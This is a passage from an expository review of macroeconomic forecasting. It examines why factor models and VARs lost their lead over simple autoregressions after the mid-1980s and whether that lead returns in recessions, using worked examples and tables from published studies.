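In the example, the autoregression should get 13% of the weight when S = 0.5, 29% when S = 0.18 and 79% when S = 0.02. When the two models are equally accurate, they should get equal weights. Clark and McCracken found that the gains from combining forecasts were often small but very consistent, and that a plain average usually did at least as well as more elaborate weights. Consistent with this, the pooled forecast kept a small lead over the autoregression after 1985, while the factor model lost its lead at longer horizons.

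### Why smaller shocks are not enough

Now suppose that the economy calms down and the standard deviations of x and u both fall by half. Their variances fall to a quarter of what they were, and S does not change:

β²(σ²ₓ/4) / (σ²/4) = β²σ²ₓ/σ²

Both models' MSFEs fall by 75%, and the relative MSFE stays at 0.71. Low volatility therefore explains why forecast errors shrank, but not why richer models lost their advantage.

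A richer model can lose its advantage when the volatility of x falls more than that of u. If the standard deviation of x falls by half while u stays the same, S drops from 0.5 to 0.125 and the relative MSFE rises to 0.95. If it falls by two thirds, the relative MSFE is 1.02 and the advantage is gone, even though x affects y as strongly as before. Inflation changed in a similarly uneven way. Its trend shocks shrank greatly, while its transitory shocks hardly shrank at all. The activity measures that forecasters used to predict inflation also became steadier.

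### A central bank that offsets what forecasters can see

The signal also falls if x has less effect on y, and monetary policy could bring this about. Suppose the central bank observes x, for example a build-up of orders that will raise output next quarter, and sets interest rates to offset a share m of its effect:

yₜ₊₁ = (effect of y's own past) + βxₜ − mβxₜ + uₜ₊₁

The coefficient on x becomes (1 − m)β, and the signal becomes

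S = (1 − m)²β²σ²ₓ / σ²

If the bank offsets 80% of the effect, it multiplies the signal by 0.2², or 0.04, because the share that remains is squared. The next table uses a variance of 1 for u, with the 80 quarters and coefficient counts from the earlier example.

| | S | Autoregression's MSFE | Richer model's MSFE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offset | 0.50 | 1.56 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 80% offset | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
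| 80% offset, variance of x nine times larger | 0.18 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The richer model's error is the same in every row. The policy removes movements in y that the autoregression used to miss, so the autoregression catches up. This is a simple version of Edge and Gürkaynak's argument that good policy leaves little to forecast. x can therefore be useless for forecasting y and still be vital to the bank, which could not offset the effect of x without observing x and knowing roughly how strong the effect is.

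In the third row the bank responds as before, but x swings three times as widely, so the part the bank does not offset is large enough to be worth forecasting. The richer model's advantage would return more strongly if the bank could offset only a smaller share of x, perhaps because its interest rate had reached zero. With an offset of 50% and the larger swings in x, S is 1.13 and the ratio is 0.50. D'Agostino and colleagues concluded that central banks should keep investing in forecasting during calm years, because the calm may end.

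If the variance of u also rises ninefold, however, S is back at 0.02 and the autoregression again forecasts better. A crisis helps the richer model only if the movements its variables can predict grow more than the surprises do.

### Coefficients from a more volatile past

So far the forecaster has estimated the coefficients from the same kind of economy as the one being forecast. In the late 1980s that was impossible, because most of the available data came from before the calm. Suppose β was 1 and the variance of x was 0.5, and the bank's new policy cuts the coefficient to 0.2. A forecaster who still uses the old coefficient predicts a rise in y of 1 for every unit of x, when the actual rise is 0.2. This adds

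(1 − 0.2)² × 0.5 = 0.32

to the richer model's MSFE. The total is 1.43 against the autoregression's 1.06, a ratio of 1.35. With a correct but noisy estimate of the new coefficient, the ratio was only 1.05.

The error fades slowly if the forecaster keeps all the old data. After 80 calm quarters added to 80 volatile ones, the estimated coefficient is about 0.6, and the ratio is about 1.09. With a rolling 80-quarter window, the volatile years have dropped out by then and the ratio is back at 1.05. Keeping all the data does even worse if x varied more in the old period, because a regression gives most weight to the observations in which x moved most. If the variance of x was three times as large before the change, the estimate after 80 calm quarters is still 0.8.

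The size of the published losses gives a rough idea of whether noise or outdated coefficients mattered more. In the example, noise alone cannot push the ratio above 1.07 one quarter ahead. The limit is higher for year-ahead forecasts because their errors overlap. If 80 quarters contain only as much information as 20 separate years, the limit is 1.26. The factor model's ratio of 1.24 for industrial production after 1985 could then come from noise, especially as D'Agostino and colleagues used ten-year windows. But the ratios of 1.48 to 1.84 for unemployment Phillips curves after 1984 are well above the limit. Stock and Watson estimated those equations on data going back to 1960, so outdated coefficients probably account for much of the loss, though chance may account for some of it.

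### Did the coefficients change, or the shocks?

D'Agostino and colleagues tested the two causes directly with a counterfactual experiment. They took each of their nine series in turn.

1. For the years before 1985 and again for the years after, they fitted a VAR to the series and three factors from the 131-series dataset.
2. They separated each VAR into its coefficients, which describe how the variables depend on their past, and its error variances, which describe the size of the shocks.
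3. They combined the coefficients from one period with the error variances from the other, and simulated 2,000 artificial histories of each mixture.
4. They measured how well the VAR forecast these histories relative to the naive forecast.

The table gives MSFEs relative to the naive forecast. "Old" means before 1985 and "new" means after.

| Series | Old coefficients, old shocks | New coefficients, new shocks | Old coefficients, new shocks | New coefficients, old shocks |
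|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 0.42 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Consumer spending prices | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Producer prices | 0.78 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Personal income | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Industrial production | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Payroll employment | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
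| Treasury bond rate | 0.69 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

For consumer prices, the VAR's ratio rises from 0.42 to 1.03 between the periods. Changing only the shocks raises it to 0.49, while changing only the coefficients raises it to 0.90. The change in coefficients therefore accounts for most of the VAR's lost advantage, as it does for consumer spending prices, personal income, industrial production and employment. For industrial production and employment, the change in shocks alone would have increased the VAR's advantage.

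Four series do not fit this pattern. For producer prices and bond rates, the VAR loses its lead only when both the coefficients and the shocks change. For the bill rate, the new coefficients account for less than half of the loss. For unemployment, the VAR never beats the naive forecast in the simulations, although the factor model's actual MSFE in 1971–84 was only about half to two thirds of the naive forecast's. Because the simulations do not reproduce the factor model's lead, they cannot explain how it shrank.

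D'Agostino and colleagues got the same results when they repeated the experiment with artificial samples of 2,000 observations. With that much data, the estimation error, k/T, is close to zero, so the loss of predictability in the experiment comes from a weaker signal rather than estimation noise. However, the experiment measures this loss against a naive forecast. An autoregression may also have exploited some of the lost predictability, and the experiment cannot separate that part from the loss specific to richer models.

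### The case for smaller shocks

Most economists who studied the causes of the Great Moderation favoured smaller shocks as the explanation. *Explaining the Great Moderation* (Giannone, Lenza and Reichlin, 2007) lists 15 studies of why GDP growth became steadier. Ten attributed the change mainly to smaller shocks, three to changes in how the economy responds to shocks, such as better inventory management or financial innovation, and two to both. The best evidence for smaller shocks is that an autoregression for GDP growth has nearly the same coefficients before and after 1984. Growth appears to follow the same pattern as before on a smaller scale, as it would if every shock had shrunk in proportion.

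Giannone and colleagues objected that this cannot be the whole story, because a proportional decline would have left Fed staff and private forecasters with the same lead over naive forecasts. They gave an example of how an unchanged autoregression can mislead. Suppose GDP growth, measured from its average, depends on one shock u with a variance of 1 in both periods:

before 1984: yₜ = uₜ + 2uₜ₋₁

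after 1984: yₜ = uₜ + 0.5uₜ₋₁

Before 1984, a shock has most of its effect one quarter later, and afterwards it has most of its effect immediately. The variance of growth falls from 5 to 1.25, but the correlation between one quarter's growth and the next is 0.4 in both periods (2/5 before and 0.5/1.25 after). An economist who sees only past growth, and not the actual shocks u, fits the same equation, yₜ = eₜ + 0.5eₜ₋₁, to both periods and finds that the variance of the estimated shocks e has fallen from 4 to 1. The economist would naturally conclude that the actual shocks shrank, although they did not.

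Before 1984, a forecaster who can infer u from other series has an MSFE of 1, against 4 for the univariate model. Afterwards both have an MSFE of 1. The richer forecast loses its whole advantage even though the shocks stay the same size and the univariate equation keeps the same coefficient.

To see whether this matters in practice, Giannone and colleagues estimated VARs with 4, 6, 7 and 19 variables on US data for 1959–1983 and 1984–2007, then swapped the shocks and coefficients between the two periods, as D'Agostino and colleagues had done. They were explaining volatility rather than forecast accuracy. The actual standard deviation fell from 2.68 to 1.28 percentage points for annual GDP growth, and from 2.66 to 0.75 for inflation. The table gives the standard deviations that each VAR implies when only the shocks or only the coefficients change.

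| Variables in the VAR | GDP growth, new coefficients only | GDP growth, new shocks only | Inflation, new coefficients only | Inflation, new shocks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 1.42 | 0.92 | 2.28 |
| 7 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 0.93 | 2.41 |
| 19 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.42 |

In the VAR with four variables, the change in shocks alone explains the whole decline in the volatility of growth. In the VAR with 19, it explains a little over half, and the change in coefficients alone explains the whole decline. These shares add up to more than the total because the two effects overlap. For inflation, the coefficients matter more than the shocks in every VAR. Giannone and colleagues concluded that what economists had called luck might be better described as "ignorance", because anything a small model's few variables miss shows up as a shock.

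That conclusion is persuasive for inflation but less so for output. A VAR with 19 variables has so many coefficients that fewer than 100 quarters of data cannot determine them well, and the estimates depend heavily on the prior beliefs that restrain them. An uneven decline in shocks also remains a possible explanation for output, although Giannone and colleagues dismissed it, arguing that a change in the mix of shocks would have altered the pattern of growth over time. In the model with x and u, if x is unpredictable from quarter to quarter, an autoregression for y has the same coefficients whatever the relative sizes of the two shocks. The variance of x could therefore fall much more than that of u, and the richer model would lose its lead without any change in those coefficients.

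### How much could monetary policy explain?

The policy explanation is that inflation became less predictable because the Federal Reserve responded to it more firmly after October 1979, under its new chair, Paul Volcker. Benati and Surico (2008), in *Evolving U.S. Monetary Policy and the Decline of Inflation Predictability*, estimated how much of the change this could explain. They first fitted a VAR with interest rates, inflation, output growth and money growth, and allowed its coefficients and shock sizes to drift. They measured predictability as the share of the variation in inflation around its trend that the VAR could forecast. This share was 70–90% until October 1979 and 30–50% once the Fed had brought inflation down. As predictability fell, the estimated long-run response of interest rates to inflation rose.

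Two things that move together may have a common cause, so Benati and Surico then changed only the policy in a small DSGE model. In the model, the central bank follows the rule

rₜ = ρrₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(φπₜ + ψyₜ)

where r is the interest rate, π is inflation, y is the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output), and φ and ψ measure how strongly the bank responds to each. On data for 1983–2005, they estimated φ at 1.92 and ψ at 0.56, which implied a predictability of 0.55. Lowering φ to values typical of a weak response raised it to 0.67 or 0.68, and lowering ψ as well raised it towards 0.75. Policy could thus reproduce between a third and a half of the decline that the VAR had shown. Benati and Surico regard this as a lower bound, since in other countries firms also stopped raising prices automatically in line with past inflation once policy became firmer. Their model holds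 that habit fixed.

This is evidence that policy made inflation less predictable, but not that it hurt richer models more than simple ones. A firmer policy makes inflation less persistent, so an autoregression has less useful information too. In the model with x and u, the richer model's relative advantage shrinks only if the bank offsets movements that past inflation does not reveal.

Fujiwara and Hirose (2011), in *Indeterminacy and Forecastability*, studied a more extreme effect of weak policy. When a central bank raises interest rates by less than inflation rises, the real cost of borrowing falls, which encourages spending and pushes inflation up further. Expectations of higher inflation can therefore fulfil themselves, and the economy has many possible paths instead of one, which economists call indeterminacy. Inflation can then move because of sunspot shocks, which are changes of belief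 with no basis in economic conditions.

It may seem odd that such an economy would be easier to forecast. Fujiwara and Hirose explain it with one equation, in which y depends on its own expected future value and on an unpredictable shock ε:

yₜ = (1/a) × (expected yₜ₊₁) + εₜ

Rearranging gives

expected yₜ₊₁ = a(yₜ − εₜ)

If a is greater than one, any gap between y and ε would grow forever, so the only stable outcome is y = ε, which nobody can forecast. If a is less than one, a gap can open and then shrink gradually, so a forecaster who sees a gap today can predict part of tomorrow's y.

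In Fujiwara and Hirose's full model, the strength of the central bank's response to inflation determines whether indeterminacy is possible. In forecasts of US inflation a year ahead over 1960–79, the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) was 2.81 percentage points with a response of 0.95, which allows indeterminacy, and 3.45 with a response of 1.05, which does not. This advantage shrank as sunspot shocks grew. Raising their standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the RMSFE under the weaker response to 3.15, and at 0.7 it was 4.07, worse than under the stronger response. The strength of the response made almost no difference to the output forecasts.

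However, both versions forecast the same years of actual data. The result suggests that a weak-policy model describes the 1960s and 1970s better, but it does not show how well anyone could have forecast inflation in those years if policy had been firmer.

Fanelli and Sorge (2017), in *Indeterminate forecast accuracy under indeterminacy*, made that comparison with artificial data. They simulated 1,000 histories from a small DSGE model under a firm policy and 1,000 under each of several versions of a weak one. For each history they forecast inflation and output growth with a three-variable VAR, an AR(1) and a random walk. Under the firm policy, the VAR and the AR(1) were about equally accurate, as they were in the Great Moderation. Under the weak policy, either could be more accurate, depending on features of the economy that the theory leaves open, such as how strongly expectations react to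 ordinary shocks. The VAR's inflation errors were also usually larger than under the firm policy. Weak policy could therefore have given richer models their earlier lead, but the theory does not imply that it did, and Fanelli and Sorge think the overlap was probably a coincidence.

Their earlier version, Fanelli and Sorge (2015), *Indeterminacy, Misspecification and Forecastability*, adds a test on actual US data. Their VAR of inflation, output growth and the Fed's policy rate did no worse against the simple benchmarks in 1984–2008 than in 1954–84, though an AR(1) was more accurate in both periods. This contradicts the factor model results less than it seems to, because a three-variable VAR had little signal to lose, whereas a model that drew on 131 series had more. But it is evidence against the explanation that weak policy by itself made every multivariate model look good.

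### What the evidence cannot separate

Separating coefficients from shocks does not separate policy from luck. Coefficients can change because firms manage inventories differently or borrowing becomes easier, even if central bank policy stays the same. A change in policy can also show up as smaller shocks. Benati and Surico report that in a DSGE model much like theirs, a firmer policy rule alone reproduces the fall in the size of a VAR's errors. The counterfactual experiments treat those errors as separate from policy, so they could understate the effect of policy.

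The timing of the breaks is limited evidence on whether policy was the cause. Most of the inflation breaks that Rossi and Sekhposyan dated came after the change in policy, but all of the output breaks came before Volcker arrived. Policy was not the main reason the output predictors stopped working, unless those earlier dates only mark the end of a recession.

In the model of a central bank that offsets x, even a forecaster with perfect data on x and y can estimate only the product (1 − m)β. The product would be 0.2 if the bank offset 80% of an effect of 1, but also if it offset nothing and the effect itself had shrunk to 0.2. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the policy, such as how interest rates respond to x and how strongly they affect y, and economists dispute both.

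If the richer model's advantage later returned, that would not show why it had disappeared either. The richer model gains when x varies more relative to u, whether policy, a change in the economy's structure or smaller shocks had weakened the signal. The return would count only against the possibility that all shocks shrink and grow in proportion, because then the advantage would never have disappeared.

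## Does the advantage return in recessions?

Richer models regain an advantage in recessions, but mainly for output, employment and other measures of real activity, not for consumer prices. In expansions they seldom beat an autoregression. Much of the gain for GDP comes from tracking a downturn that has already begun, and all the estimates depend on a few recessions.

### Output growth since 1992

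Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, forecast US GDP growth with real-time data and scored expansions and recessions separately, using the NBER's dates. Their tests run from 1992 to the end of 2010. The benchmark was an AR(2), and its rivals were of several kinds:

- Two nonlinear autoregressions. One takes account of how far output has fallen in a recession, and the other is a Markov-switching model, which moves between one set of coefficients for expansions and another for recessions.
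- A DSGE model, a VAR and a Bayesian VAR.
- A switching factor model, which condenses several series into one factor that behaves differently in expansions and recessions, and adds that factor to an autoregression for GDP growth.
- The Blue Chip forecasts, from a survey of private forecasters.

Every method made larger errors in recessions. In expansions the simple autoregressions, linear and nonlinear, were the most accurate, though the DSGE model and a VAR with financial variables did relatively well. Siliverstovs (2017), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, summarizes which differences were statistically significant. In expansions no method did better than match the AR(2). In recessions only the switching factor model and the Blue Chip forecasts were significantly more accurate, while the DSGE model was slightly but not significantly better and the VARs were worse.

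The VARs had more variables than the AR(2) but lost to it in both phases, so adding variables was not enough. The model that won in recessions allows the economy to behave differently during them, and it predicted the timing and depth of the fall in output better than the Blue Chip forecasters. Chauvet and Potter concluded that forecasters would gain a lot from keeping separate models for normal times and for abrupt changes. But their evidence comes from only two recessions, in 2001 and 2007–09, which together make up 11 of the 76 quarters.

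### The evidence from 216 US series

GDP forecasts might be unusual. Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, repeated the comparison for 216 quarterly US series from 1985 to mid-2018. Their benchmark was an AR(4), and the richer model added five factors extracted from 102 of the series. They estimated both models on revised data, using an expanding window that began in 1960. For forecasts more than one quarter ahead, they extended each recession past the NBER's end date, because growth measured over a whole year stays low for a while after a recession ends.

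The table gives the factor model's RMSFE (not MSFE) divided by the AR(4)'s for the median series, and the share of series for which the factor model was more accurate.

| Horizon | Median ratio, expansions | Median ratio, recessions | Series won, expansions | Series won, recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.009 | 0.953 | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| Two quarters | 1.038 | 0.943 | 25.0% | 63.0% |
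| Four quarters | 1.065 | 0.913 | 24.5% | 69.4% |

The median MSFE ratio four quarters ahead is 1.13 in expansions and 0.83 in recessions. Over all quarters, the median RMSFE ratio is 1.006 and the factor model is more accurate for 47.7% of series, so the overall result alone makes the two methods look equally good.

When the factor model improved forecasts, the gains were also much larger in recessions. For the 5% of series with the largest gains in each phase, it lowered the one-quarter-ahead RMSFE by at least 41% in recessions and at least 7.5% in expansions. For about 45% of the series, the factor model was more accurate than the benchmark only in recessions. It was more accurate in both phases for about 20% and in neither for about 30%.

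Series of the same type gave similar results. The factor model did best for the national accounts, industrial production, employment and unemployment, inventories and orders, and business balance sheets. It did moderately well for earnings and productivity, interest rates, money and credit, and consumer sentiment. It could not beat the AR(4) in either phase for many series on housing, prices, household balance sheets and stock prices, and it tended to do worse at all times for exchange rates.

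The next table shows five prominent series four quarters ahead, again as ratios of RMSFEs.

| | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.76 |
| Private investment | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| Hours worked | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Consumer prices | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

For hours worked, the factor model was significantly better than the AR(4) in a Diebold–Mariano test over all quarters, but its RMSFE was 20% higher in expansions, which make up most of the sample. Consumer prices are the exception, because the factor model was worse in both phases. One quarter ahead, the ratio of its RMSFE to the AR(4)'s was 1.00 in expansions and 1.34 in recessions.

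Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, found a similar divide between types of series. They compared univariate models, factor models, other methods for many predictors and averages of forecasts. The methods that use many series, and the averages, were best for industrial production and employment. For changes in inflation they did worse than an autoregression, and the best forecast came from an ARMA(1,1):

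yₜ₊₁ = α + ρyₜ + θeₜ + eₜ₊₁

This equation adds the latest forecast error, e, to an AR(1). When ρ is zero and θ is negative, it has the same form as Stock and Watson's trend-plus-noise model. Its success therefore supports their explanation of why an ordinary autoregression is a weak benchmark for inflation. The best forecasting equations also changed a lot over time.

#### More factors, larger gains and larger losses

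Siliverstovs and Wochner repeated their test with one factor and with ten. Four quarters ahead, the median ratios were as follows.

| Factors | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.019 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 1.065 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 1.087 | 0.902 |

Adding factors to a forecasting model increases its gains in recessions but also its losses in expansions, when the signal is too weak to offset the extra estimation error. Going from one factor to five greatly improved recession forecasts, but going from five to ten improved them only a little and still made expansion forecasts worse.

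Averaging many small models was the safest approach during the Great Moderation, so such an average is a harder benchmark than the AR(4). Against an equally weighted average of single-predictor forecasts, the five-factor model's median ratio four quarters ahead was 1.067 in expansions and 0.932 in recessions. This is almost the same pattern as against the AR(4), which suggests that a plain average captures only a little of what the factor model gains in a recession.

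The significance tests are less clear-cut than the ratios. Against the AR(4), the factor model was significantly better at the 5% level for 48.1% of series in recessions and 20.4% in expansions. Those tests check only whether the factors have any effect, which is a lower standard than better forecasts. For example, the factor model counted as significantly better at the 10% level for consumer prices one quarter ahead in expansions, although its RMSFE was very slightly higher than the AR(4)'s. Against the average of small models, where Siliverstovs and Wochner used the ordinary critical values, the shares were only 16.7% in recessions and 2.3% in expansions.

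### How a few quarters can decide an average

A model can beat an autoregression overall while losing to it most of the time. Suppose a test covers 100 quarters, 10 of them in recession.

| | Quarters | Autoregression's MSFE | Richer model's MSFE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 90 | 4 | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| Recessions | 10 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |
| All quarters | 100 | 7.6 | 6.18 | 0.81 |

The autoregression's squared errors add up to 90 × 4 + 10 × 40 = 760, and the richer model's add up to 90 × 4.2 + 10 × 24 = 618. The richer model's MSFE is 19% lower overall, even though it is less accurate in expansions, which make up 90% of the sample.

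The reason is that the overall ratio weights each phase by its share of the autoregression's squared error, not by its share of the quarters:

overall ratio = (expansions' share of the error × 1.05) + (recessions' share of the error × 0.60)

Recessions account for 400 of the 760 points of the autoregression's total squared error, or 53%, so the overall ratio of the richer model's squared error to the autoregression's is 0.47 × 1.05 + 0.53 × 0.60 = 0.81. On average, the richer model's squared error is 16 points lower in a recession quarter and 0.2 points higher in an expansion quarter, so one recession quarter offsets 80 expansion quarters.

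D'Agostino and colleagues found that richer models led in 1971–84 but lost that lead in 1985–2002, during the Great Moderation. About a quarter of the earlier period was in recession, against about a tenth of the later one. Fewer recessions would have reduced the richer model's lead even if its accuracy in each phase had stayed the same. In the example, reducing the number of recession quarters from 25 to 10 raises the overall ratio from 0.70 to 0.81, which shrinks the lead but does not erase it. The lead could disappear if the later recessions were also mild. With recession MSFEs of 10 for the autoregression and 9 for the richer model, 10 recession quarters give an overall ratio of 1.02.

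Siliverstovs and Wochner describe averages over the whole sample as distorted. That is fair if the average is used to judge accuracy in a typical quarter. But the average is still the right basis for choosing a model if a forecaster must use the same one throughout and their losses grow with the square of the error, unless future recessions are rarer or milder than those in the test period.

#### Running sums of error differences

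Researchers can see where a lead comes from by adding up the differences in squared error as they occur:

Gₜ = sum, from the first forecast up to date t, of (autoregression's squared error − richer model's squared error)

The sum rises whenever the richer model is more accurate and falls whenever the autoregression is. A steady upward slope means the richer model is slightly more accurate in most quarters. A flat line with a few jumps means the two are about equally accurate except in a few quarters, which account for most of the average difference.

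Suppose the 10 recession quarters in the example are quarters 61 to 70. The sum falls by 0.2 a quarter to −12 after 60 quarters, rises by 16 a quarter to 148 during the recession, and then falls slowly to 142 by the end. Dividing 142 by the 100 quarters gives 1.42, the difference between the two MSFEs. A chart of this sum would show that the whole lead came from one recession.

The fluctuation test averages these differences over a moving window, so it dates the gains only roughly. The running sum shows the gains quarter by quarter, but it has no boundary lines for judging whether a jump is larger than chance would produce.

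When Siliverstovs and Wochner plotted these sums for their 216 series, the sums jumped more often than they rose or fell steadily. In most expansion quarters the typical difference was close to zero, especially late in long expansions such as those of the 1990s and 2010s. In recessions the differences were larger in both directions, and the typical one favoured the factor model. For about three quarters of the series, the method that forecast better four quarters ahead in recessions also did so over the whole sample.

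For about half of the price series, the two methods were equally accurate most of the time, but the factor model made much larger errors in a few quarters. For another tenth, the factor model was slightly but persistently less accurate.

*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) summarizes such a path with a measure from finance, the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall in the running sum from any earlier peak. In the example it is 12, the loss that builds up during the first 60 quarters. A central bank that adopted the richer model at the start would have had 15 years of slightly worse forecasts before seeing any benefit, and might reasonably have abandoned the model by then.

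### Tracking a recession or foreseeing one

A sophisticated model could outperform an autoregression in recessions by predicting them in advance or by detecting them sooner once they have begun. Forecasts of the current quarter, called nowcasts, help distinguish these two explanations because researchers can track the errors as data arrive.

In the 2019 version of the paper, Siliverstovs compared an AR(2) with a Bayesian model designed by the economists Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark and Massimiliano Marcellino. The model uses 12 monthly indicators, including payrolls, retail sales, industrial production, housing starts and stock prices. The test used real-time data for 1985 to the third quarter of 2011, which gives 93 quarters of expansion and 14 of recession. Each quarter has four forecasts, made in the first week of each of its three months and of the following month. The table shows RMSFEs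 in percentage points.

| Forecast date | AR(2), expansions | 12 indicators, expansions | AR(2), recessions | 12 indicators, recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1.71 | 1.70 | 4.34 | 3.71 |
| Second month | 1.71 | 1.68 | 3.80 | 2.63 |
| Third month | 1.69 | 1.71 | 3.75 | 1.59 |
| Month after the quarter | 1.69 | 1.63 | 3.72 | 1.56 |

In expansions the monthly indicators hardly helped at any date. In recessions the richer model's RMSFE was 15% below the AR(2)'s in the first month, when no figures for the current quarter were available, 31% below in the second month and 58% below in the third. By the third month the richer model was as accurate in recessions as in expansions, while the AR(2)'s error was still more than twice as large in recessions.

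On the last forecast date, the richer model's RMSFE over all 107 quarters was 22% below the AR(2)'s. The 14 recession quarters, 13% of the sample, accounted for about 90% of the total reduction in squared error. In the third month they accounted for more than 100% of it, because the richer model was slightly less accurate than the AR(2) in expansions.

The gain grew within the quarter, which suggests that the model was mostly tracking the downturn as data arrived. Even the 15% gain at the start is not clear evidence that the model predicted downturns in advance. Eleven of the 14 recession quarters came after the first quarter of a recession, so the previous quarter's indicators could already have shown the downturn.

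Tracking a recession as it happens is still useful. GDP figures for a quarter appear about a month after it ends, so a central bank that knows in the third month how fast output is falling can act earlier. Warning a year ahead is a different task, and the evidence that models can do it well is weaker. Garciga and Knotek (2017), in *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, forecast GDP growth using other series from the national accounts, such as consumer spending. Over short horizons their forecasts were more accurate than an AR(2)'s. The gains were largest in recessions, modest in expansions and hard to find four quarters ahead. Dovern and Ziegler (2008), in *Predicting Growth Rates and Recessions*, tested surveys, composite indexes, real indicators and financial data in real time. Almost all of them improved short-run forecasts of growth, but the results were mixed for growth four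 quarters ahead and for recessions.

These results seem to conflict with those of Siliverstovs and Wochner, whose factor model gained most in recessions at the longest horizon. Two differences may explain this. They used revised data, which matters most when the economy is turning and first estimates are least reliable. They also extended each recession past its official end, so many of the year-ahead forecasts they counted as recession forecasts were made after the downturn began. It is easier to forecast how deep a recession will be and how long growth will stay low than to forecast that a recession will start.

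#### Ranges in a recession

Letting volatility change over time improved forecast ranges during the Great Moderation but could make forecasts worse in a recession. Siliverstovs compared versions of the indicator models with constant and with stochastic (time-varying) volatility, using a probability score for which lower is better. In the first month of the quarter, stochastic volatility lowered the 12-indicator model's score by 0.26 in expansions but raised it by 0.20 in recessions. It lowered the score of a five-indicator version by 0.30 in expansions and raised it by 0.48 in recessions.

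In the fourth quarter of 2008, for example, output growth was far below any forecast range based on the recent past. The constant-volatility model still had wide ranges because its data went back to 1970, so it gave the outcome a higher probability than a model that relied on recent data. By the third month, enough data had arrived to move the centre of the forecast towards the outcome, and stochastic volatility improved the scores in both phases.

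### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers few recessions. The NBER dates only three between 1985 and 2018, and half of the 14 recession quarters in Siliverstovs's sample belong to the one that began in late 2007. Nearly all of the 216 series cover the same three recessions, so they are not independent tests. A factor model that happened to suit the financial crisis would look good for dozens of series at once.

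Siliverstovs and Wochner addressed this by starting their forecasts in 1980, which added the two recessions of the early 1980s. Four quarters ahead, the median ratio in recessions rose from 0.913 to 0.927, and the share of series for which the factor model was more accurate rose from 69.4% to 70.8%. These small changes are reassuring, and the result fits the Federal Reserve staff's earlier advantage in forecasting real activity, which also came from recessions.

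The choice of estimation window matters more. When Siliverstovs and Wochner replaced the expanding window with a rolling one, the median ratio four quarters ahead was 1.033 in expansions and 0.986 in recessions, and the factor model was more accurate for only 52.8% of series in recessions. They describe the difference between the phases as slightly less pronounced, but the typical gain in recessions fell from 8.7% to 1.4%. One possible reason is that a model's estimates of how the economy behaves in a recession come from earlier recessions. If the rolling window kept its initial length of 99 quarters, the data for a forecast made at the end of 2007 would start in 1983 and include only the mild recessions of 1990–91 and 2001. The expanding window would also include the severe ones of the 1970s and early 1980s. Dropping the volatile past helps in calm years, as it did for Phillips curves, but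 may remove the only examples of a crisis.

If every method's errors grow in proportion during a recession, the ratio of a model's errors to the autoregression's stays the same. But a few very large errors make that ratio less certain, because one or two quarters can determine it.

#### Sorting forecasts by what happened

Another objection is that researchers decide which forecasts to score as recession forecasts after seeing the outcomes, which can reward a forecaster who is always gloomy. Goulet Coulombe calls this the "forecaster's dilemma" and credits a 2017 paper by Lerch and others with identifying it.

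Suppose growth is 3% in nine quarters out of ten and −3% in the other, and nobody can tell in advance which quarter will be bad. The forecast with the lowest MSFE is the average, 2.4%. A pessimistic forecaster with no extra knowledge always forecasts 2%.

| | Forecast of 2.4% | Forecast of 2% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFE in good quarters | 0.36 | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| MSFE in bad quarters | 29.16 | 25.00 | 0.86 |
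| MSFE in all quarters | 3.24 | 3.40 | 1.05 |

The pessimist's MSFE is 14% lower in bad quarters, purely by habit. A researcher who looked only at recessions would recommend the worse forecast.

The last row helps test whether pessimism alone explains the wins in recessions. Over the whole sample, a constantly pessimistic forecast cannot beat an unbiased one that uses the same information, so a richer model that wins both in recessions and overall is probably not winning through pessimism alone. The factor model did both for GDP, investment, hours and unemployment four quarters ahead, where its RMSFE over all quarters was 9% to 18% below the AR(4)'s. Across the full set of series, it won for 69.4% in recessions but only 47.7% overall. For at least a fifth of the series, then, it won in recessions but not overall, and pessimism or chance could explain those wins.

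The nowcasts give more convincing evidence that gains in recessions reflect more than habitual pessimism. A model that habitually forecasts too low does better in recessions but makes larger errors in expansions, as the table shows. The 12-indicator model's errors in expansions stayed about equal to the AR(2)'s, while its errors in recessions fell by more than half as data arrived.

Two approaches avoid this problem. One is to judge the whole path of gains and losses, as the running sum does, without selecting quarters by their outcomes. The other is to sort forecasts by something known when the forecaster made them. Dotsey and colleagues did this for inflation forecasts, using the recession probability from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

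Pessimistic forecasts can still be useful if they aren't treated as the most likely outcome. Leroux and colleagues suggest using the most pessimistic forecast from a large set of models as a worst case, which becomes more realistic as a crisis approaches. They also found that forecasts from different models spread further apart when measures of economic uncertainty were high, and a forecaster can see that spread at the time.

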